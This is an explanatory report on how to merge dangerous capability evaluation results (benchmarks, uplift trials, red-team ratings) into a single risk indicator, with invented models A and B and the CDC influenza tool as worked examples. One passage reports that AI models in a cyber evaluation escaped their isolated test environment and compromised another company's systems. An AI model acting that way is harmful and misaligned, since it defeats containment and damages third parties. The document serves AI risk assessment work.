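# Combining Dangerous Capability Evaluations into a Single Risk Indicator

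## Evaluation results, risk indicators and the reasons for combining them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and autonomous work such as AI research without human direction. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to apply.

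Dangerous capability evaluations produce results in different forms. A question set gives a percentage, an experiment with volunteers gives a difference between two groups, and a week of probing by a virologist may give several pages of notes. A composite indicator is a single figure computed from several such results, which are called its components. Two defensible methods of computing it can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

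### Three kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its result is a score, usually the share that the model gets right. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy includes questions on biology, chemistry and computer security related to what a malicious person might want to know, while LAB-Bench consists of practical tasks from biology research. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists both among the benchmarks in common use. An evaluator can run a benchmark quickly on any number of models under the same conditions, so the scores are easy to compare. However, they are rather weak evidence of danger. A correct answer about a laboratory technique shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it.

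Evaluators measure how much an AI model helps people with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. They typically give both groups the internet, give one group the model as well, and count the successes. They then report the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Suppose each group has 80 people, and 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it. The difference is ten percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 23. The data therefore fit both a model that has no effect on the success rate and one that more than doubles it.

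Trials in biology have had different results for different tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes two. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and the researchers found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task.

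Neither finding can be used directly in an index. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%. Musheno gives neither the groups' success rates nor a confidence interval. And "no significant effect" among 153 people does not rule out a moderate effect, as the invented 160-person trial above shows.

In a red-team exercise, experts try to get harmful performance out of a model. They report documented successes, each with a record of what the model did, or a judgement, in words or on a scale, of how much the model would help someone with bad intentions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates red-teaming as more accurate than open benchmarks, because specialists can bring in sensitive details, but also as more expensive. It repeats a suggestion from Barrett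 and colleagues to run the cheaper benchmark first, then use red-teaming if the score points to a high potential for misuse.

A score based on expert judgement depends on who gives it, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the rater. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three domain experts score how actionable the harmful content in models' answers was. The experts agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model that did the same scoring roughly preserved the experts' ordering, but its scores ran 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale.

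The stronger kinds of evidence, red-team and uplift results, also apply only to the model tested and become obsolete as new models appear, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For this reason, and because of cost, their own work at the research organisation SaferAI relies on benchmarks. Anyone combining all three kinds of evidence will therefore tend to have benchmark scores for nearly every model but lack red-team or uplift results for some.

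### From an indicator to a tolerance

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that provides evidence of how large a risk is, such as a benchmark score, the result of an uplift trial or a count of AI-assisted break-ins. Its threshold is the value at which a developer has committed to act. The threshold is based on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a developer or a society is willing to accept, ideally stated as a harm and its probability.

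An invented cyber example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, connects the three. It is easiest to follow from the far end:

1. The tolerance is a chance of less than 1% a year that the model causes economic damage of $500 million.
2. Experts judge what a model would have to be able to do before that chance rose too high. They express the answer as a score on Cybench, a suite of hacking exercises, and put the threshold at 60%.
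3. A developer whose model reaches 60% must keep it under a stated level of security against theft ("level 3" on an existing scale), which holds the chance below 1%.

Any two of the tolerance, the threshold and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. With a stricter tolerance, the developer needs either a lower threshold or better security. Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links are still hard to establish, and the example depends on experts being able to say what a score of 60% on a set of exercises means for criminals in the real world.

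Some older industries state how much risk they tolerate. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), who cite these figures in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that AI developers mostly set thresholds on capability and use it as a proxy for risk. Some have not set even these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% on the relevant criterion because it had described benchmarks that could serve as key risk indicators but had set no thresholds on them.

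### What lies between capability and harm

Capability is one component of risk. Jin and colleagues define dangerous capability as a potential for harm, with the actual harm also depending on the user's intent and on where and how the model is deployed.

Musheno pictures the relation as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the expertise, money, materials, equipment and people available to that actor. A model can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures, but explaining uranium enrichment does not provide centrifuges. So the same model, with the same test scores, may make a harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory while leaving a novice far short of it.

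For misuse, Murray and colleagues break the risk into how many actors would attempt the attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Intent affects the number of actors. A capability test bears most directly on the likelihood of success and is a much poorer guide to how many people want to attack. If that number doubles, the risk doubles even though every test score stays the same.

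The distance between capability and harm also varies by domain. Biological weapons require materials and physical work, whereas a cyber attack takes place entirely online. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a route out of their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models carried out many of the steps between capability and harm by themselves. A cyber score of 0.8 and a biology score of 0.8 therefore do not represent the same amount of danger. Strictly, a composite of capability results is an indicator of capability, and it becomes an indicator of risk only with further assumptions about actors and obstacles.

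### Why combine the results at all

One reason to combine evaluation results is that there are so many of them. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists eight example evaluation methods, from question sets to simulations. Murray and colleagues count four broad risks that the Code treats as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that used only three of the methods on each risk would have twelve sets of results for every model, and a single set often contains several tests. Few boards or regulators can keep several dozen numbers in mind and weigh them consistently from one release to the next.

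Thresholds are another reason to combine results. If a developer has promised to act when a model can give substantial help to a novice, and four tests bear on the question, someone has to decide what counts as "yes" when the results are split two against two. Deciding this after seeing the results leaves room for convenient readings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the EU Code's risk tiers. Providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable tiers in advance so that they cannot loosen their tolerance shortly before a release. A rule for combining results should also be set in advance, since a developer could change the outcome just as easily by changing the rule.

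A combined indicator also helps with comparing models over time. Developers often run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, in which they check whether a new model scores consistently lower than an earlier one that they judged safe enough to release. This is quick and sensible, but the reference point can move. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which companies keep comparing new models with recent ones while the absolute risk climbs unnoticed. If each of five releases scores four points above the one before, an indicator on a fixed scale would show the full twenty-point rise.

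Combining results can also reveal risks that separate tests miss. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may fall below the level of concern on its own but rise above it in conjunction with another. For example, a model that can both plan an intrusion and write working code is more worrying than a model that can do only one of these. Separate thresholds for planning and coding would miss this added risk if the model stayed just under each.

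Jin and colleagues object to most, if not all, ways of combining evaluation results into a single indicator. They argue that rescaling cannot make results comparable when benchmarks use different models, protocols and scales, and that a single number would be meaningless even within their own unified set of tests, because the entries have different units. They instead publish a profile with separate entries for a model's knowledge, the robustness of its restrictions, and the frequency and severity of its harmful output. Across the twelve commercial models they tested on chemical and biological subjects, these entries correlated only weakly to moderately (between 0.33 and 0.56), so an average would have hidden real differences.

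The objection is strongest against adding up scores that measure different things. It is weaker against methods that first convert every result into one meaningful quantity, such as a probability of harm, though the conversion has its own problems. Reporting a profile of separate results does not avoid combining them, because whoever approves or refuses a release from a profile with three entries will still weigh them somehow, probably without writing down the weights.

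### Four kinds of combined output

People who do combine results end up with one of four things. The simplest is a weighted index: put the components on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each should count, and merge them by a formula. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) contains a working example, which merges a model's safety score *s* with a measure *c* of its general capability:

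score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets on a dashboard. At *w* = 0 only the safety score counts, and at *w* = 1 only the model's lack of capability does. A higher result is more reassuring. Since the user can change *w*, one model has a range of scores, and choosing among them requires judgement because no test result determines the right weight.

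A statistical model can estimate an underlying ability from scores on many questions or tests. The analyst assumes that one or a few unobserved abilities explain the scores, and infers them from the pattern of successes and failures instead of choosing weights by hand. Jin and colleagues estimate hazardous knowledge this way. Their method accounts for each question's difficulty and, unlike a plain percentage, gives a standard error with every estimate.

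A modelled risk estimate is expressed in terms of harm rather than test scores. Murray and colleagues aim to produce statements of the form "X% probability of more than Y dollars in annual cyber damages", using expert estimates for the steps between a benchmark result and a loss. Unlike an index value of 62, such an estimate can be compared directly with a risk tolerance, but it requires many more assumptions.

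The last kind of output is a verdict, such as "threshold reached", "moderate" or "critical". Decision-makers usually see the evidence in this form. A verdict may rest on any of the other outputs or on a committee's reading of all the evidence, and developers have their own rules for reaching one. The EU *Code of Practice* lets signatories express an estimate in numbers or in words, as a risk score, a matrix of probability against severity, a probability distribution or in another adequate form.

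### Two invented models

A single example makes the differences between these outputs easier to see. The invented figures below describe two hypothetical models, A and B, after four biology evaluations. Every component is already on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means more dangerous capability.

| Component (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | 0.95 | 0.60 |
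| Laboratory-protocol benchmark | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Uplift trial | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Red-team rating | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Model A answers almost every question about biology and laboratory protocols correctly, yet volunteers who worked with it did barely better than those without it. Model B has middling benchmark scores, but its volunteers gained much more. The red team rated the two models nearly alike. An evaluator who trusts the benchmarks, perhaps thinking that the volunteers had too little practice with the model, will worry more about A, while one who thinks that only the trial comes close to what a malicious novice would experience will worry more about B.

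## Putting unlike results on one scale and weighting them

The table for models A and B put test scores, a trial result and a red team's rating on a single scale from 0 to 1. To do this, an evaluator has to make a series of choices that people who rank countries by competitiveness or technology have faced for decades. Their standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

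The handbook breaks the work into ten steps. The builder of an index defines what it should measure, selects the data, fills in missing values and checks how the indicators relate to one another. The builder then normalises the indicators, weights them and aggregates them (merges them using a chosen formula). The final steps are to test how much the result depends on these choices, trace the result back to the underlying data, compare it with other indicators and decide how to present it.

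Mistakes in the early steps of building an index are hard to repair later. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. In an index of biological capability, a knowledge benchmark resembles an input because a novice needs knowledge, among other things. An uplift trial is closer to an output measure because it tests what the novice manages to do. An evaluator may want to include both, but should decide why beforehand.

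Missing values are a bigger problem, because many models will have benchmark scores but no uplift trial. The handbook distinguishes values that are missing at random from values that are missing because of what they would have been, and notes that no statistical test can identify the second kind. Developers probably pay for trials mostly on the models that worry them. If so, giving an untested model the average result of the tested ones would overstate its danger, while giving it a zero would treat it as safe only because it hadn't been tested.

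### Methods of normalisation

Multiple-choice benchmarks need a correction before anyone compares them with other tests, because a model that guesses blindly on four options will get about 25%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, corrects for guessing and for faulty questions before it computes its index of general capability. The two corrections fit in one formula:

normalised score = (*s* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*)

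Here *s* is the raw score, *g* is the expected score from random guessing, and *c* is the highest score a perfect model could reach given the errors in the test. If each question has four options and none are faulty, a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.60. The original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has an error rate of 40% in its hardest tier. The ceiling there is therefore 0.60, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.75.

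The formula only removes the effect of blind guessing. On four-option questions, a model that can always rule out two wrong options and then guesses between the other two scores 0.50, which the formula corrects to 0.33. The evaluator also has to know the error rate, which usually requires an audit of the questions. With four options, the division increases both the differences between scores and their margins of error by a third.

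Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings such as how much the model thinks. That suits a dangerous capability evaluation, where the concern is what a determined user could get out of the model. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, and a model tested in ten settings has had more chances of a lucky score than one tested in two.

A corrected score still depends on how hard the questions are, so 0.60 on one benchmark may represent far more ability than 0.60 on another. Min-max scaling addresses this by placing each model between the worst and the best:

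normalised score = (*x* − worst) / (best − worst)

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest result on each test to 0 and the highest to 1, as the usual method for composite indicators. Suppose that models on a benchmark range from 40% to 70%, and that model C scores 70% and model D scores 55%. C gets 1.00 and D gets 0.50. In uplift trials, where results range from 0 to 20 percentage points, C's volunteers gained 5 points and D's gained 12, so C gets 0.25 and D gets 0.60. With equal weights, C averages 0.63 and D averages 0.55. These scores can change when somebody else releases a model, because its results can extend the range.

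Now a new model scores 100% on the benchmark and 10 points in its trial. This stretches the benchmark's range, so C's benchmark score falls to 0.50 on the common scale and D's to 0.25, and the averages become 0.38 for C and 0.43 for D. The two have swapped places, though nobody has retested either. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the best and worst values as of a starting date, but later models will then score above 1.

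Standardisation, or the z-score, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It has the same drift, because every new model changes both numbers, and extreme results have a large effect on the index. Unlike min-max scaling, it gives every component the same spread. Paruolo and colleagues point out that no simple rescaling of this kind can produce both a fixed range and equal spreads. Ranking the models avoids trouble with outliers but discards the distances between their scores, so a dangerous jump and a trivial improvement can look alike.

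Human baselines give the scale a meaning that does not depend on which models happen to exist:

normalised score = (*x* − novice) / (expert − novice)

Scores can be rescaled so that 0 is a typical novice's result and 1 is a typical expert's. If novices score 30%, experts 70% and the model 60%, the model gets 0.75. This is probably the easiest scale to explain to a board, but the baselines are also measurements, often of a few people whose time is expensive. If another group of experts had averaged 62%, the same model would have got 0.94. The result also depends on whether the experts could use the internet, how long they had, and whether the test covered their own specialty. A score of 1 on a quiz means only that the model matched the experts on that quiz, and the experts may have laboratory skills that the quiz does not measure.

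The last method measures the distance to a threshold, most simply by dividing the score by the threshold. The OECD gives the example of measuring each country's progress toward the Kyoto Protocol's target for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. With a threshold of 60% on the Cybench hacking exercises, as in the invented tolerance example earlier, a model that scores 45% is at 0.75. This figure is directly relevant to the decision, but its usefulness depends on how well the threshold is set. If one team sets its threshold cautiously and another loosely, 0.9 on the first scale may be less worrying than 0.7 on the second. Changing a threshold also changes every past score on that scale.

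### What a single number leaves out

An index reduces an uplift trial's effect and interval to one number. Suppose an evaluator scores a gain of 40 percentage points as 1.0. The 160-person trial described earlier found a gain of 10 points, with an interval from about minus 3 to 23, so it scores 0.25. A trial ten times larger with the same gain would also score 0.25, but its interval would run from about 6 to 14, which would justify considerably more confidence that the model helps at all.

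On this scale, A's 0.10 is a gain of 4 points, for example from 20% to 24%, and B's 0.50 is a gain of 20 points, from 20% to 40%. If each trial had 80 people per group, the 95% interval for the 16-point gap between the two gains would run from about minus 3 to 35 points. The trials would not rule out that the models help novices equally, but an index built on 0.10 and 0.50 includes B's advantage without showing this uncertainty.

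Converting a trial to one number also leaves out the success rate without the model. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both count as 10 points, but the first doubles the number of people who succeed. If 80% of volunteers succeed unaided, the largest possible gain is 20 points, and no model can score above 0.5.

Putting red-team ratings on the same scale as benchmark scores also hides the fact that the ratings are lower bounds. A model that gives experts a harmful protocol can do at least that much, but a failed attempt shows only that one team, with its particular skills and a fixed number of hours, did not succeed. A benchmark score is an estimate that could be too high or too low. When 0.45 from a red team appears beside 0.90 from a benchmark, readers cannot tell that the true value of the first might be 0.45 or 0.80. Evaluators can keep some of this information by recording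 the rating as a lower bound, along with the team's hours and access, and by also computing the index at plausible higher values.

### From success rates to capability levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) offers a way of getting from raw results to one number without comparing models with each other. Irregular is a company that tests the security of AI systems, and its procedure runs as follows:

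1. Build tasks that test one capability, each with a clear pass or fail, a controlled environment and a defined level of difficulty.
2. Run every task several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
3. Calculate the share of successful attempts at each level of difficulty.
4. Plot those shares against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero.
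5. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That difficulty is the model's capability level.

Suppose one model succeeds on 100%, 95%, 90%, 8% and 0% of attempts at five increasing levels of difficulty, and a second succeeds on 70%, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If a model's capability level is the point where its success rate falls to 10%, the first model is just below level 4 and the second is halfway between levels 4 and 5, although the second is much less dependable on easy tasks. With a cut-off of 50%, the first model would be at about 3.5 and the second at 2. A low cut-off makes sense if an attacker can try again, because 20 independent attempts at a 10% success rate give an 88% chance of at least one success. A higher cut-off is more sensible when a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

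A low cut-off also needs many runs. If the true success rate is 10%, an evaluator has a 12% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts. The task designers set the levels, so the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and level 4 in hacking may not match level 4 in biology. Irregular concedes that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but defends doing so because decisions often need a number. The procedure also leaves out jailbreak testing (attempts to get past a model's refusals), so a large part of what red teams find would need separate treatment.

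Irregular then compares the levels with threat models, which describe how a particular attack would unfold. Several combinations of capabilities may make an attack possible, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum for at least one combination. When the threat is an AI agent attacking a large corporate network on its own, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself, but becomes serious once the model can also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to the next. This rule needs no weights, but the evaluator has to set the minimum levels.

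### Choosing the weights

Most composite indicators weight their components equally. The OECD notes that equal weighting is still a choice, and that it can hide the lack of any basis for choosing other weights. If each of the four results gets a quarter of the weight, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55, so A looks more dangerous.

But this gives the benchmarks half the weight only because there are two of them. An evaluator might prefer to average the two benchmarks first and then give each kind of evidence one third of the weight. Then A gets (0.925 + 0.10 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.49, and B gets (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.53. The same four results now make B look more dangerous. If the trial and the red team split the remaining weight equally, A scores higher whenever the benchmarks have more than about 41% of the total.

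The same thing can happen by accident when somebody reorganises a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a statistical model to the average scores from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers are unchanged. A plain average has the same problem. If the publisher of the knowledge benchmark issued it as separate virology and bacteriology tests, and A scored 0.95 on both and B 0.60, five equal weights would give A 0.67 and B 0.56, and A's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.11. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions in future. For a weighted index, fixing the weight of each kind of evidence before choosing the tests is a simpler safeguard.

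The gap between A and B is not large compared with the uncertainty under either weighting scheme. With 80 people per trial group, uncertainty in the trial results alone gives the gap a margin of error of about ±0.12 under four equal weights and ±0.16 under three. If the red team's 0.45 for A is only a lower bound and the true value is 0.60, A leads B under both schemes.

Experts can set the weights directly. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a number of points, typically 100, over the components. The OECD finds that this works for at most 10 to 12 components; beyond that, the task is too taxing. The method usefully makes judgements visible, but a virologist and a benchmark designer may well divide the points differently, and averaging their answers then produces weights that neither of them chose.

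Another approach derives the weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the combination of components that captures the most variation between models, and gives more weight to components that move together. This can work badly for dangerous capabilities. If five benchmarks rise together from one model to the next while the uplift trial results follow a different pattern, the method will give the trial little weight, even if it is the only component that involves real people trying to do the task. Paruolo and colleagues add that such weights are hard to explain, and cite an index of market regulation that switched to a simpler method.

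An evaluator could also give more weight to more precise results. A common statistical rule sets each weight in proportion to 1 / (standard error)². A benchmark of 400 questions has a standard error of about 0.025, and the trial above has one of about 0.17 on the same scale, so the benchmark would get nearly 50 times the weight of the trial. That would be right if both measured the same thing, but the benchmark measures knowledge and the trial measures what novices can do, so the trial would barely affect the combined score. According to the OECD, weights based on data quality have a related bias toward whatever is easy to measure. A sounder rule would rate each result's relevance and reliability separately and then combine the ratings, for instance by multiplying them.

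Some figures for the reliability of benchmarks already exist. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring system called BenchRisk in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that lower either. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8, and restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.56 points.

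BenchRisk scores benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five dimensions (longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility). GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gets 70 for correctness but only 5 for longevity, its lowest score, and averages 43. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that one of BenchRisk's authors helped to create, has the highest average, 74, and a lowest score of 51. An evaluator who used the averages as weights would count GPQA a bit more than half as much as AILuminate, and one who used the lowest scores would count it about a tenth as much. Weighting by the lowest score makes some sense, because the other four dimensions matter little if a model has seen the answers in training.

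There are reasons to use BenchRisk only as one input. When five of its authors independently scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, and McGregor and colleagues call the overall agreement moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They intend to let benchmark authors score their own work without submitting evidence, which creates a temptation to inflate scores once a higher score means more influence over a safety decision. The 26 benchmarks do not include the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, LAB-Bench or Cybench. The scores measure only reliability, so a reliable test of the wrong skill would still score well.

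### Stated weights and effective weights

Even carefully chosen weights may not do what their author intended. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so averages the three scores. They measure each component's importance by its squared correlation with the final index, which is roughly the share of the index's variation associated with that component.

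In their first case the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7, against 1 each for teaching and administration. The importance of publications is then 7/9, or 0.78, and that of teaching and administration only 1/9, or 0.11, each, so the dean has in effect ranked her staff mainly by publications. (Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016 for teaching and administration, but their own definition gives 0.11.)

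She can fix this by standardising the scores so that they vary equally. In the second case she has done so, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Each now has an importance of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications, so a strong researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research under a formula meant to treat them equally.

The same arithmetic applies to A and B's four components. Suppose that across many models all four have equal variance, the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, and no other components are correlated. A component's effective weight, an older measure from psychometrics, is its share of the index's variance, calculated from its covariance with the index. With stated weights of a quarter each, the effective weights are 32% for each benchmark and 18% each for the trial and the red team. The benchmarks together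 therefore have an effective weight of 64%, compared with a stated weight of 50%. Averaging them first and giving one third to each kind of evidence lowers their combined effective weight to 31%, close to the third the evaluator intended.

Unequal variance could have a larger effect. If the standard deviation across models is 0.25 for benchmark scores and 0.08 for uplift results, the benchmark scores have about ten times the effective weight of the uplift results when their stated weights are equal. Min-max scaling does not prevent this, because two components can both run from 0 to 1 and still have very different standard deviations.

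Changing the weights often cannot give each component of an index the importance its makers declared. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that in most of them the components were too strongly correlated for any set of positive weights to do so.

Still, the stated weights fix the rate at which one component can make up for another. With four equal weights, a drop of 0.1 in A's knowledge score and a rise of 0.1 in its trial result always cancel out, whatever other models score. That rate matters for judging one model against a fixed threshold. When the index ranks models or tracks them over time, the effective weight matters, and it depends on which models are in the comparison.

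Correlation is not always a reason to cut a weight. In the OECD's example of an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. One could call including both double counting, or treat them as two separate aspects of readiness. Similarly, models that know a lot about pathogens tend to be good at laboratory protocols, but someone who wants to cause harm may need both. The evaluator has to consider what the components are supposed to represent, not just how correlated they are.

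### A working precedent: the influenza tool

Since 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and outside experts have used a weighted index, the *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, to assess the danger of flu viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. The tool produces separate scores for "emergence", the risk that a virus will start to spread easily between people, and "impact", the risk of serious harm to public health if it does. The CDC does not combine the two scores.

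Both scores use the same ten elements. Four describe the virus: its genetic make-up, the kind of cells it binds to, how well it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it. Three concern the population: existing immunity, disease severity, and how closely the virus matches available vaccines. The other three are how widely the virus has spread among animals, which animals it infects, and how often people have caught it. Specialists score each element from 1 to 10 and also give the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague, so the final score comes with a range.

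The weights come from a ranking. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* has an appendix that records how it began, at a meeting in October 2011. As *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* relates, participants picked the most important element for each question, then the most important of those left, until they had ranked all ten. They broadly agreed on the top and the bottom of the list. Severity came first for impact and ninth for emergence. The agency's weights match a formula that uses nothing except the rank *k*:

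weight = (1/10) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/10)

The top element gets 0.293, the second 0.193 and the last 0.010, and the first three together have 63% of the weight. The experts don't have to say how much more important one element is than another, but the formula then sets those ratios without their input. With the evidence ranked in the order trial, red team, protocol benchmark, knowledge benchmark, the four-element version gives A a score of 0.36 and B 0.52. With the order reversed, A scores 0.81 and B 0.58.

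The tool can also handle missing data. When the H7N9 virus began infecting people in China in 2013, laboratories had not finished the experiments on transmission between animals, the second most important element for emergence. The scorers tried values of 1, 7 and 10 for this element, with 7 as their best guess, and got emergence scores of 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. The impact score moved only from 7.1 to 7.5, because transmission has little weight there. When the data arrived a month later, the new emergence score was 6.4, the same as with the best guess. An evaluator whose model has no uplift trial could do the same, and use the spread of the results to judge how much to spend on the trial.

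The framework requires that no element duplicate another. Yet the scorers justified their guess of 7 partly on the grounds that animal transmission correlates with cell binding, genetic make-up and human infections, which are also elements. A virus adapting to people will tend to score high on several of them at once, so as a group they probably have more effective weight than their ranks suggest.

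The CDC's tool for assessing flu viruses counts scores from 1.0 to 3.9 as low risk, 4.0 to 7.9 as moderate and 8.0 to 10.0 as high. The CDC states that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic and does not measure risk precisely, and its designers considered comparing viruses more important than the exact scores. The CDC (2024) rated an H5N1 bird flu virus from a human case in Texas as moderate risk, similar to earlier H5N1 viruses, and took this as support for the government's existing response. The moderate band is so wide that it would be compatible with many different responses.

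Officials do not always choose the highest-scoring strain. For the national vaccine stockpile, they picked an H5N1 strain that scored 5.61 over others that scored 5.94 and 5.99, after considering production deadlines, contracts and which vaccine viruses were available.

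## Averaging, multiplying or taking the worst case

The flu tool and the indices for models A and B all combine their components with a weighted average. Using another formula can reverse a ranking even when the scores and weights stay the same. The table below applies five common formulas to the four results for A and B, with equal weights. The components *x*₁ to *x*ₙ run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more dangerous capability.

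| Formula | Definition | Model A | Model B | Looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 0.44 | 0.55 | B |
| Plain product | *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ | 0.04 | 0.09 | B |
| Minimum | lowest *x* | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Maximum | highest *x* | 0.95 | 0.60 | A |

The formulas disagree because A scores higher on both benchmarks, while B scores higher on the uplift trial and the red-team rating. If A had matched or beaten B on all four, every formula would have placed it level with B or above. An evaluator can check for this before choosing a formula and, if it holds, order the two models without deciding how to merge their scores. The evaluator would still need a formula to determine whether a model crosses a threshold, because A's four results can produce anything from 0.04 to 0.95 depending on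 how they are combined.

### What each formula assumes

A formula allows compensation when a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. An arithmetic mean allows it fully, point for point when the weights are equal. This works well when the components are imperfect measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. If two benchmarks both test knowledge of laboratory protocols, their average is probably a better estimate of that knowledge than either score alone. Averaging works badly when a harm requires several different abilities. Someone who knows the theory perfectly but can't keep a cell culture alive would get a middling average, but would fail at a task that needs both.

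Multiplying scores makes sense when several conditions must all hold. Suppose an attacker has to find a flaw in a computer system and then write code that exploits it. If a model gives the attacker a 50% chance of finding the flaw and a 40% chance of writing the code once the flaw is found, the chance of doing both is 20%. This works because the inputs are probabilities. A score of 0.90 on a protocol benchmark is the share of questions answered correctly, so A's product of 0.04 is not a 4% chance of anything. A product also shrinks as components are added. Three components at 0.8 give 0.51 and ten give 0.11, so an evaluator who adds tests makes every model look safer.

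The geometric mean corrects for the number of components, so three scores of 0.8 and ten scores of 0.8 both give 0.8. Components compensate for each other in proportion, so doubling one cancels out halving another. A rise of a given number of points therefore raises the mean most when it is in the lowest component. Raising A's trial score from 0.10 to 0.20 would lift its geometric mean from 0.44 to 0.53, while raising its red-team rating from 0.45 to 0.55 would lift it only to 0.47.

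This is awkward when the lowest component is also the least certain. With 80 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for A's trial gain of 4 percentage points runs from about −9 to 17 points. If the true gain were 9.4 points or more, A would overtake B on the geometric mean. A measured gain of zero would make A's geometric mean zero, despite benchmark scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but would lower its arithmetic mean only from 0.60 to 0.58. A negative gain would leave the geometric mean undefined. An evaluator can avoid both problems by setting a floor, but the score then depends heavily on the floor chosen. With a measured gain of zero, A scores 0.37 with a floor of 0.05 and 0.25 with a floor of 0.01.

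If the indicator is the minimum score, a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another. This method assumes that a harm needs every component and that the weakest one sets the limit. An extra test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer could lower the indicator by adding a test that its model fails.

The maximum suits tests that measure alternative routes to the same harm. If a model could help an attacker through either of two unrelated methods, being poor at one doesn't reduce the risk from the other. An extra test can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a single lucky score can set the figure. For A, the maximum is 0.95 because of one knowledge benchmark. That figure would be right only if answering questions about biology were enough to cause the harm.

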